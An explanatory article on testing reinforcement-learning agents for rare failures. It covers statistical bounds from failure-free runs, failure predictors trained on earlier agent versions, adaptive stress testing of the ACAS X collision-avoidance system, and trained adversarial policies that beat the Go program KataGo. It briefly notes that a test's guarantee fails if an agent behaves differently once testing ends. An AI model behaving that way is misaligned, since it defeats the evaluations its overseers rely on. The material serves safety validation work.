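# Adversarial testing and formal guarantees for reinforcement-learning agents that must rarely fail

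## Background: agents, rare failures and what counts as a guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a number, called the reward, that scores what just happened. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play board games, drive simulated cars and keep simulated bodies upright. Real cars, aircraft and robots are harder candidates because a single mistake can kill someone.

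An agent that fails once in a million runs may pass every test its developers give it and still fail after release. Two bodies of work address this problem, and they produce different kinds of evidence. In adversarial testing, also called falsification, engineers search for situations that make the agent fail. In formal safe learning, they prove mathematically that the agent stays safe under certain assumptions about its environment.

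### States, actions, rewards and episodes

The standard model of an agent in its environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) defines it by its parts, which reduce to a tuple (S, A, P, R, d₁) if the rules stay the same from step to step. S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. P gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. R gives the rewards, and d₁ is the probability distribution of the first state. Shorter introductions such as *Reinforcement learning* (2024) leave out d₁, but it matters for safety testing because the starting situation is often the only thing a tester can set.

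The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting situation to an end, and the return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects during that episode.

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives a small example. A robot collects empty soda cans in an office, and its battery is either high or low. In either state the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one. When the battery is low, it can also return to its base and recharge. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α, and never empties it. A search that starts on a low battery leaves it low with probability β and empties it with probability 1 − β. The robot receives a reward of 1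 for each can it collects and −3 if the battery runs out and someone has to rescue it.

The textbook doesn't specify the numbers, so suppose that α is 0.9, β is 0.99, a search brings in two cans on average, and an episode lasts two periods, or ends early if the battery goes flat. A bold policy always searches. A cautious policy searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one. From a high battery, the bold policy has an expected return of 3.995 and the cautious policy 3.8. Training for expected return will therefore favour the bold policy, even though it occasionally strands the robot, because the penalty is too small and too rare to outweigh the extra cans.

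The probability of any particular episode is a product, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes out step by step. Leaving the rewards aside, it is

d₁(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

The developers can compute the π factors by running the agent's network, but they usually do not know the P factors, which depend on the environment. Testing and proof differ mainly in whether they require knowledge of P. Developers can sample from this product without knowing P, simply by running the agent, but to prove something about all the episodes that could occur, they have to know or assume something about P.

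Real agents seldom see the whole state. A robot in a building may get the same view of a door in many places that call for different actions. Murphy treats such cases as partially observable MDPs, in which the policy chooses actions using the current observation and any memory the agent keeps of earlier ones.

### Failure as a yes-or-no outcome

The return is a poor measure of safety because it mixes accidents with ordinary performance. Safety work starts from a specification, a precise definition of what counts as a failure. For example, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, require that two aircraft never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. This is a safety property, meaning that a certain bad event does not occur, and one recorded flight is enough to show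 a violation. No finite recording can refute a requirement that something good eventually happens, because it might still happen after the recording ends. Adding a deadline, such as "within 100 seconds", makes the requirement testable.

Given a specification, every episode either counts as a failure or does not. In the DeepMind paper *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) write the outcome as C = c(x, Z), which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Here x is the initial condition, the part of the starting situation that the tester can choose, and Z is all the remaining randomness in the agent and the environment, which the tester can neither set nor observe. An initial condition can be more than a first state. For a driving agent, it might be the shape of the track, which stays fixed and affects every step of the episode.

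The failure probability is then

p = E[c(X, Z)],

the average outcome when the operating conditions supply the initial condition X and chance supplies Z. For the can-collecting robot, x is the battery level at the start, Z decides how much each search drains, and failure means a flat battery. Under the bold policy, an episode that starts on high fails only if the first search drops the battery to low and the second empties it, which has probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. An episode that starts on low fails with probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, some twenty times as often. If 95% of episodes start on high, p is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.0199, or about 0.0019: roughly one episode in 500.

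That figure depends on both the robot and its operating conditions. If a fifth of the episodes start with a low battery, perhaps because the night shift forgets to plug the robot in, p rises to about 0.0048 with no change to the policy. A failure probability is therefore incomplete unless the operating conditions are stated with it.

Other authors divide x from Z differently. In the formulation of Corso and colleagues, the tester may choose a whole sequence of disturbances, such as every gust of wind or every step a pedestrian takes, and a probability model gives the likelihood of each sequence. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) set the problem up in much the same way in their NASA presentation, *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*. The failure probability is still an expectation of a yes-or-no outcome, but the tester controls a different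 amount of the randomness, which changes how hard a search can push the agent.

### Four claims about a tested agent

People who report on an agent's safety tend to make one of four claims, and readers easily take one for another.

To show that an agent can fail, a tester needs one run and a specification that the run violates. Such a run is a counterexample. It disproves the claim that the agent never fails, but it doesn't show how often the agent fails. The tester may have started the agent in a situation that rarely arises in operation, or in one that cannot arise. If the situation cannot arise, the counterexample provides no information about the failure probability p. If the run took place in a simulator, the developers also have to ask whether the real system would have behaved the same way.

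The claim "we looked and found none" requires only a search that found no failures. Lipkis and Agogino describe sampling as a one-sided "proof" because it can refute safety but cannot establish it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software, and the commentary *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception he allowed, which is that if a function has finitely many inputs, testing them all proves it correct. The exception rarely helps with learned agents, because track shapes and body poses vary continuously and cannot all be tested. It doesn't apply to the robot either, even though the robot has only two possible starts, because the outcome also depends on Z. Under the bold policy, one run from each start will most likely go well, but that would not prove the policy safe.

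The value of a clean test record depends on how the tester searched for failures. The bold policy has an 82% chance of getting through 100 random episodes without a failure. Corso and colleagues write that a system counts as safe if testers find no failure after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances, but that conclusion depends on what "adequate" means. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, lists a lack of adequate coverage metrics among the weaknesses of testing. Without such metrics, testers who report a thorough search can't show how much of the range of possible disturbances it covered.

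To claim with 95% confidence that an agent's failure probability is below ε, the tester has to draw episodes independently from the operating conditions, keep the agent unchanged throughout and count every failure. If the true failure probability were ε or higher, the probability of seeing no failures in n episodes would be at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Once this drops below 5%, a tester who has seen no failures can state the bound. For ε = 1/500, that takes 1,497 episodes. The 95% describes the method, which would wrongly pass an agent with a failure probability of ε or higher at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular agent meets the limit. If developers repair the agent after a failure, they have a new agent, and the episode count restarts from zero.

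This formula does not apply to episodes from an adversarial search, because the tester chose them for being difficult. They can contribute to an estimate of p only if the tester corrects for that choice. The bound also applies only to the conditions the episodes came from. *Science of Safe AI* warns that statistical methods rely on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice, and that they work poorly when the inputs change.

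The claim "failure is impossible under these assumptions" requires a description of the environment, a specification and a proof that connects them. It requires no test runs, and no amount of random testing could establish it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system using the same three parts, which it calls a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The proof for the robot takes two steps. In the textbook's model, the battery can go flat only during a search that starts when the battery is low. The cautious policy never searches when the battery is low, so it never flattens the battery, whatever α and β are and however many episodes it runs.

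### A guarantee is a conditional statement

The proof's only assumption about the world was that a search started on a high battery never empties it. But batteries age, and if after two years a long search can drain a high battery completely, the cautious policy will strand the robot even though the theorem is still true. A guarantee has the form "if these assumptions hold, then failure is impossible, or has at most this probability", so it doesn't apply to a robot for which one of the assumptions is false.

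An engineer can try to make a proof more reliable by assuming less about the environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that the world model err on the conservative side where feasible, so that it covers at least everything that could happen. But if the model allows that any search might empty the battery, only policies that never search are provably safe, and the robot collects just the cans that people bring to it. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop worried that systems built around exaggerated worst cases could become overly cautious and therefore less safe.

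Guarantees also differ in strength. A hard guarantee rules out failure, while a probabilistic one limits its chance. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), most methods that start with knowledge of the system's dynamics offer strict guarantees, and methods that learn without such a model offer probabilistic or confidence bounds. This is to be expected, since the first group assumes more.

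The guarantees of recent methods still depend on conditions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), an agent learns the dynamics from data, using a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and hands control to a backup when necessary. The paper proves a lower bound on the probability that the agent respects its constraints at all times. The proof assumes that engineers already have a safe backup controller and a known region of states in which the system can remain, and that the dynamics are smooth. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) have the agent satisfy its constraints in a finite number of sampled versions of the dynamics at once. They prove safety throughout learning with high probability, under "regularity conditions", which are technical requirements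 on how well behaved the problem is. Someone assessing a real machine has to check separately whether it meets these conditions.

### What "weak assumptions" means

Adversarial testing requires only that the tester can run the agent, choose its starting situation and recognise a failure. Corso and colleagues call this treating the system as a black box, a mapping from inputs to outputs that the tester can sample without knowing how the system works inside. Methods that use the system's internals can prove that failures are absent, but they scale poorly to large systems because they must consider every possible execution.

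Uesato and colleagues stated the contrast in 2018. They wrote that methods for safe exploration typically rely on strong knowledge of the environment's dynamics or on assumptions about the accuracy of a learned model, whereas adversarial testing approaches "make weak assumptions, but also do not provide guarantees". They called the two complementary and suggested using testing to check whether the assumptions behind a safe-learning method hold. Their paper is about finding rare failures efficiently, and it makes these points in a few sentences on related work, without working out how to combine the two.

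The weak assumptions behind testing still have to hold, including the assumption that failures can be detected. A simulator can immediately report that a simulated body has fallen over, but outside the simulator somebody has to watch, and Uesato and colleagues count human supervision among the main costs of real-world evaluation. Their remark about guarantees is right about failure search, which can find no failures in an unsafe agent. It applies less well to the paper's second task, which is to estimate p to within a chosen factor with a chosen probability of error. For that estimate, the tester also needs a distribution of initial conditions that matches the conditions in which the agent will work.

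## Setting a failure target and seeing how far random testing gets

To judge whether an agent is safe enough, we first need a limit on how often it may fail, such as one fall per 100,000 episodes. Random testing can then show that the agent is within that limit by running it on episodes drawn from its operating conditions and counting the failures. This provides a statistical guarantee. Stricter limits require more test episodes, and the strictest limits in use require more than anyone can practically run.

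### Choosing the failure, the unit and the rate

A failure target needs a unit of exposure as well as a number. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives two examples. The software that protects Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor acts only when something has gone wrong, so its requirement was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. Flight-control software runs continuously, so its requirement might be one failure per billion flight hours. For agents that work in separate episodes, the natural unit is the episode, but then developers have to keep the episode length constant. If failures are spread evenly over time, halving the length halves the failure probability per episode without making the agent any safer.

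The one-in-a-billion figure comes from civil aviation. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures by severity. A major failure may occur on the order of once per 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once per ten million, and a catastrophic one, which normally destroys the aircraft and kills several people, once per billion. British regulators derived the last figure for Concorde and the rules that followed it. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, and assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 different ways to fail catastrophically. Dividing the resulting one accident per ten million hours among 100 failure conditions gives one per billion for each. The limit therefore applies to a single failure condition, and applying it to a whole aircraft would be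 100 times stricter than the regulators' standard. The FAA also warns that the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Driverless cars are usually compared with human drivers. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, puts the national rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. State rates range from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so the same car can look safe or dangerous depending on the region a developer chooses for comparison. A developer can also set a limit by weighing the harm of accidents against the benefit of driving. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million good miles, so a car that has such accidents more often than once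 per 100 million miles does more harm than good.

Some published targets are hard to test against. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which half the respondents would accept driverless cars with a crash rate below 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population". A tester would have to convert that into a rate per mile or per trip. The paper's figure for robots that handle objects, one failure per 10,000 items, can be used directly.

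The definition of failure can also change the conclusion. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis from 2021 to 2024. It counted crashes serious enough to report to the police. Overall, Waymo had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers, but in Austin it had more. Waymo counts crashes with injuries, over a longer period, and reports 84% fewer than the human benchmark in Austin. Both results can be true because they cover different types of crashes and different periods.

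### The bound from a clean record

After n episodes without a failure, the 95% bound is the value of ε at which (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance of such a clean record, falls to exactly 5%:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), which is close to 1 − 3/n when n is large. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 99.9% it becomes 6.9. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% therefore takes about 2.3 times as many episodes for the same bound, whereas making the bound ten times stricter at the same confidence takes ten times as many.

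The formula does not depend on the size of the agent's network, the number of states, or how the environment works. Rearranging it gives the amount of failure-free testing each target requires.

| Failure | Target | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence | Source of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection software does not act | 1 per 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* |
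| Robot mishandles an object | 1 per 10,000 items | 30,000 items | He and colleagues |
| Road death, at the US average for 2025 | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 272 million miles | NHTSA |
| One catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft | 1 per billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours | FAA |

An agent whose true failure probability equals the limit has only a 5% chance of finishing this test without a failure. The chance rises to 37% at a third of the limit and 74% at a tenth. A fairer plan allows some failures and runs longer to compensate. With one failure the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

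Measuring a failure probability p takes far more episodes than bounding it. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) shows that the number of random episodes needed for a given relative accuracy grows in proportion to 1/p. For a standard error of 10% of p, a tester needs about 100/p episodes, enough to see roughly 100 failures. Importance sampling, which tests more often where failure is likely and reweights the results, can reduce that number.

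### A humanoid, an aircraft and a fleet of cars

Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, a tester needs about 330,000 random episodes, more than the roughly 275,000 used to train the agent. The chance of having seen no falls is still 37% after 110,000 episodes and 14% after 220,000. (An appendix to the paper gives this last figure as above 50%, which contradicts the formula printed beside it.) The test is still practical because simulated falls cause no injuries. At the speed the researchers report for a larger batch of runs, 330,000 episodes take about ten days on one processor.

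Such a test is impossible for the aviation target, because one aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to complete three billion failure-free hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years, even with 10,000 copies on test at once.

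In simulation, a thousand processors, each running at a thousand times real speed, would complete three billion flight hours in about four months. The bound would then hold for the simulated aircraft, and the engineers would have to show that the real one fails no more often.

Aircraft makers reach such numbers by analysis instead. If two control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in ten billion. Showing that one channel meets its own failure rate takes only 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. The calculation depends on independence, which the FAA requires applicants to justify. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence between separately written programs at these failure rates. The same analysis is doubtful for two networks trained on the same data, since both may fail in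 a situation missing from that data.

Driverless cars lie between these extremes. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77 for the same areas. That is about 182 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. The 95% interval around Waymo's rate is roughly 0.58 to 0.78, so chance cannot explain the gap. The mileage is also enough to show that Waymo has a lower rate of crashes causing serious injury or death, taken together. The published figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate, and even the upper end of the 95% interval for Waymo's rate of these crashes is less than a sixth of the human rate.

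Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to show much about deaths alone. At the national average, 271.3 million miles would bring about three deaths. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes over that distance, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.10 per 100 million miles on their rate. That equals the national average, so the record would only just show that the cars are no worse than average. Showing that their rate is half the average would take 545 million miles without a death, or about 860 million with one. The comparison is also rough, because the national figure counts deaths instead of crashes and includes freeways and country roads. Waymo publishes no separate result for fatal crashes because, it says, its cars have not driven enough miles.

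### How the guarantee fails

The bound assumes that episodes are independent, the agent does not change, and test conditions match deployment. Any of these assumptions can be false without this being detectable from the test results.

Test conditions most often differ from real ones because the tests are run in a simulator. He et al. warn that simulated testing may underestimate real risk, because the simulated machine and its surroundings are both approximations. Suppose that one real trip in 10,000 meets a road layout that the simulator never produces, and that the agent crashes on a tenth of those trips. The real failure probability is then at least one in 100,000. A million clean simulated trips would give a bound of three in a million, which is too low, and a billion would give an even more misleading bound of three in a billion. If the tester can defend an upper limit q on the share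 of real episodes that the simulator does not represent, then 3/n + q is a valid bound. In practice q will usually be much larger than 3/n, and more simulation does not reduce it.

Real-world testing needs no simulator, but it still assumes that an agent will perform in deployment as it did in testing. Waymo notes that its cities get no appreciable snow, so its mileage is no evidence about driving in snow. The assumption also fails if the agent behaves differently once testing is over.

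Episodes that share a cause of failure are not independent. A tester who runs an agent 100 times on each of 1,000 tracks has 100,000 episodes, but if the track alone determines whether the agent crashes, there are only 1,000 independent trials and the bound is 3/1,000. In the humanoid tests, Uesato and colleagues drew starting poses from a pool of 60 million, collected from 100,000 runs of another agent. A bound from random draws is sound for that pool. Applied to standing poses in general, it would rest on at most 100,000 independent runs, all reflecting how one agent stands.

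Hourly and per-mile rates depend on a related assumption, that one hour is as dangerous as another. A million one-hour tests will not reveal a fault that appears only in the ninth hour of operation. Butler and Finelli note that if the failure rate changes during a mission, testers must examine each part of the mission separately, which requires even more testing.

A tester can stop a run with no failures at any time and claim a failure rate of at most 3/n for the n episodes completed, since stopping early only weakens the claim. The mistake is to extend a run after a failure until the results look good again. Suppose a tester plans for no failures in 3/ε episodes, sees one, extends the run to 4.7/ε in the hope of no more, and is ready to extend it to 6.3/ε after a second. Each of these tests is valid if chosen in advance. Used in sequence, they pass an agent whose failure rate is exactly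 ε about 9% of the time instead of 5%, and every further extension raises that figure.

Developers who repair an agent and rerun the same cases cannot use a clean result to bound its failure rate, because they chose the new agent for passing those cases. Suppose an agent fails in ten of 100,000 episodes, and the developers retrain it until it passes all ten. A clean second run on the same 100,000 cases shows that those ten faults are gone, but the agent may still fail in other cases. Uesato and colleagues saw this effect when they replayed the starting poses that had made their humanoid agents fall during training. One of the five finished agents survived all of those poses but still fell from others.

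Testing each version on fresh cases solves most of this. A smaller problem is that developers who test version after version will eventually pass one by luck. If 20 successive versions all sit exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one gets a clean record is 64%. Dividing the permitted 5% error among the 20 tests corrects for this, but it raises the bound from 3/n to 6/n, so each version needs twice as many episodes.

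Some engineers have hoped to avoid restarting the count by extrapolating from the history of repairs. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet their flight target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

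## Searching for failures

In random testing, nearly all episodes involve situations that the agent handles easily. To find failures more efficiently, an adversarial tester needs evidence of where they are likely, and an agent that rarely fails provides very little.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A failure predictor f(x) estimates the chance of a fall from each starting pose x, so a tester could use it to run the agent only from the poses with the highest estimates. Training the predictor requires examples of falls, but the simulated humanoid falls only about once in 110,000 episodes. Running the finished agent for as many episodes as its whole training took would produce two or three falls, far too few for a network to learn which poses are dangerous.

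In 2018 Uesato and colleagues got around this by learning from earlier versions of the agent. Those versions fell much more often, and the developers had already run them during training, so the data cost nothing extra. The method works as follows:

1. For each training episode, record the initial condition, whether the agent failed, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the agent's actions to make it explore.
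2. Discard the earliest episodes, in which the agent fails very often whatever the situation.
3. Train a network on the remaining episodes to predict failure from the other recorded values.
4. Draw n initial conditions from the operating conditions, and compute the predicted chance that the finished agent fails from each.
5. Run the agent once from the initial condition with the highest prediction.
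6. If the agent survives, return to step 4 and draw n new ones.

The researchers set n to 1,000 for a driving agent and 10,000 for the humanoid. Such large values were practical because computing a prediction takes far less computation than simulating an episode. They drew new candidates each time because an imperfect predictor may be wrong about which initial condition is most dangerous, and the search could otherwise get stuck on the wrong one. With a perfect predictor, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the single most dangerous initial condition.

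A simplified case shows why old failures help. Suppose the chance of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g measures how difficult situation x is and h measures how weak version θ of the agent is. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the finished one, its episodes contain 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The finished agent's h remains poorly known, but it multiplies every prediction by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking, which is all that step 5 uses. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its predecessors. If a driving agent adopts a new way of taking corners late in training, the old episodes contain few or no examples of the crashes it causes.

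Uesato and colleagues tested five agents on each task. The driving agents raced on simulated tracks, each described by 12 numbers, and failed if they touched a wall. The humanoid agents had to stay standing and failed if the head dropped below 70 centimetres. On driving, the search needed a median of 5 episodes to find a failure, compared with 1,000 for random testing. On the humanoid, it needed 33, compared with 110,000. The worst cases were 11 and 56 episodes, so the gain did not come from a single agent. The humanoid search took 6 minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

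They also tried replay, which needs no predictor: they reran each agent from the initial conditions that had made it fail during training, most recent first. On the humanoid, replay took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing. One humanoid survived all of those starting poses, so they had to test it randomly instead. On driving, replay found no failures for any of the five agents. The developers had trained them on unusually sharp turns, so fewer than 20 of the recorded crashes were on tracks that the operating conditions could produce. The finished agents drove all of those tracks without crashing.

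These results show that a failure predictor has a very large advantage over random testing, but not that it beats other kinds of search. Uesato and colleagues left out established methods such as the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the worst results so far. Their reason was that these methods need a graded score, and the failure signal here was yes or no. But the simulator tracked the humanoid's head height, and the lowest height in each episode could have served as a score.

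### Rewarding a second learner for likely failures

The failure predictor chooses only how an episode starts. Some dangers build up during the episode, as when a pilot turns towards another aircraft and then begins to climb. In adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out in full, a second reinforcement learner controls the disturbances at every step. The tester supplies a probability model p(x | s), which gives the likelihood of disturbance x in state s. The second learner then receives these rewards:

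- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the episode ends in a failure;
- −d if the episode ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing;
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the last reward favours disturbance sequences that are likely as a whole. If the gap between the bonus and the miss penalty is large enough, the learner does best by finding any failure first and then looking for a more likely one. Without the likelihood term, the search would return failures of little use, since an oncoming car can always swerve into the agent's lane at the last moment. Before the learner finds its first failure, it can still improve its reward by reducing the miss distance.

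Under the can-collecting robot's bold policy, an episode that starts on a low battery can fail in two ways. Either the first search empties the battery, with probability 0.01, or the first does not and the second does, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. A stress test should return the first path because it is slightly more likely. The total failure probability is 0.0199, almost twice the probability of the returned path. With dozens of steps and continuously varying disturbances, there may be an enormous number of failing paths, and the highest likelihood among them is a poor guide to the total failure probability.

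Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe the most likely failure as a bound on the likelihood of the others. The bound holds for each other path individually, provided the search has found the true maximum. They warn that the learner may settle on a local maximum instead. The method also needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. In their crosswalk example, the learner moves a pedestrian and distorts a car's sensor readings. If the pedestrian model is wrong, the "most likely" collision may be one that real pedestrians rarely cause.

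The main test was on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. Other researchers had tried to prove properties of such systems, usually on simplified models, but Lee and colleagues tested the actual software. They received it in compiled form and could not read its internal state, so their learner chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so the search could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led to it.

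The researchers drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US radar data, choosing starting positions likely to bring the aircraft together. The second learner controlled how the pilots flew, except that they obeyed each instruction to climb or descend after a few seconds' delay. After 2,000 simulated flights per encounter, the search had found near-collisions in 18 of the 100. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the pilot started to climb from below the other aircraft. Others required a pilot to begin by steering against the instruction, or to dive or climb suddenly at a passing aircraft, which the researchers considered extremely unlikely.

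For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed one. Near-collisions were therefore possible in at least 18 of the 100 encounters, but this is not a failure rate. In random simulations of almost six million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000. The search may have missed some near-collisions among the 82, because in a separate comparison it found them in more encounters the longer it ran. Random sampling found no near-collisions in the same computing time.

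Stress tests with three aircraft found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, and some of these exposed a design weakness. The aircraft coordinated in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. Each was then instructed to follow the same climb rate, which left them at similar heights as they closed in on one another. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, but finding it again was a useful check on the search, which had not been directed towards it.

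A variant of the method compares two systems by rewarding the learner for making one fail while the other does not. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 flights in which ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS avoided it, and 39 in which the reverse happened. Developers could use the same comparison to check whether a retrained agent fails in situations that its predecessor handled.

In a later NASA study of a version for small drones, Lipkis and Agogino reported that the learned disturbance policy caused a failure in 97% of cases. This rate is about five times the airliner prototype's, but the difference doesn't measure relative danger, because the aircraft, the pilots' reaction time and the definition of a near-collision all differed. Both rates also depend on how much the learner controls and how well it has trained.

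### Trained opponents and the Go program KataGo

A human attacker may adapt to an agent's weaknesses, unlike wind or an inattentive pilot. The most thorough public tests of this kind involve KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This program could make only legal moves, but it could query KataGo's network to predict the replies.

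An untrained attacker loses every game and so has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained the attacker against a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and switched to stronger versions as the attacker began to win. The failure predictor also learned first from weaker versions of its target.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and ran the search again. The new attacker led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, because KataGo misjudged the danger to groups of that shape. This "cyclic" attacker beat KataGo nearly every time, although it lost to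 human amateurs.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the cyclic attack to its training, and the new networks stopped losing to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained that attacker further against a defended network. This raised its win rate from 0% back to 92%, with 8% of the computation used for the defence. The results depend on how many positions KataGo examines before each move, because it plays better when it examines more. It exceeds human strength at about 64 positions.

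| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Positions KataGo examines per move | Games the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 network | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
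| May 2024, trained on further attacks | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a companion article on the same experiments. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. KataGo's developers added positions from this attack and from the retrained cyclic attacker to its training in February 2024. The May network still lost more than half its games to another cyclic attacker.

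Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training an attacker against KataGo and then training KataGo against that attacker. With a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had just trained on, but the final attacker still won 42% of its games. The defences made attacks harder, as the attackers' low win rates at high search settings show, but did not remove the weakness. Most of the successful attacks were new variants of the cyclic one.

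An agent can look robust only because the search for failures was weak. The versions of KataGo from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds looked robust at the time because the attackers trained against them won few games, but the attacker from the ninth round later beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier attackers had got stuck during training, and that these versions were no harder to beat than the last version.

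Fixing every known failure doesn't show that none remain, even after nine rounds of repairs. Go should be a favourable case for such repairs, since the rules are fixed, the attacker has few options per move and the agent is far stronger than any human. These win rates matter for an agent that people have a reason to attack, but they don't measure how often it would fail in ordinary play, because few opponents would stumble on the cyclic attack by accident. They also describe KataGo networks from 2022 to 2024 and may not apply to the current version.

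### Fuzzing and current tools

Fuzzing comes from software testing. A fuzzer keeps a pool of test inputs, makes small changes to the most promising ones, runs the program on the results, and adds any interesting new input to the pool. MDPFuzz, from 2022, applies this to reinforcement-learning agents. It also models the sequences of states seen so far to steer the search towards new behaviour. Evolutionary searches are similar, but work with a population of inputs and breed new ones from those that gave the agent the lowest rewards. Unlike adaptive stress testing, neither method needs a probability model, so neither has a built-in preference for likely failures.

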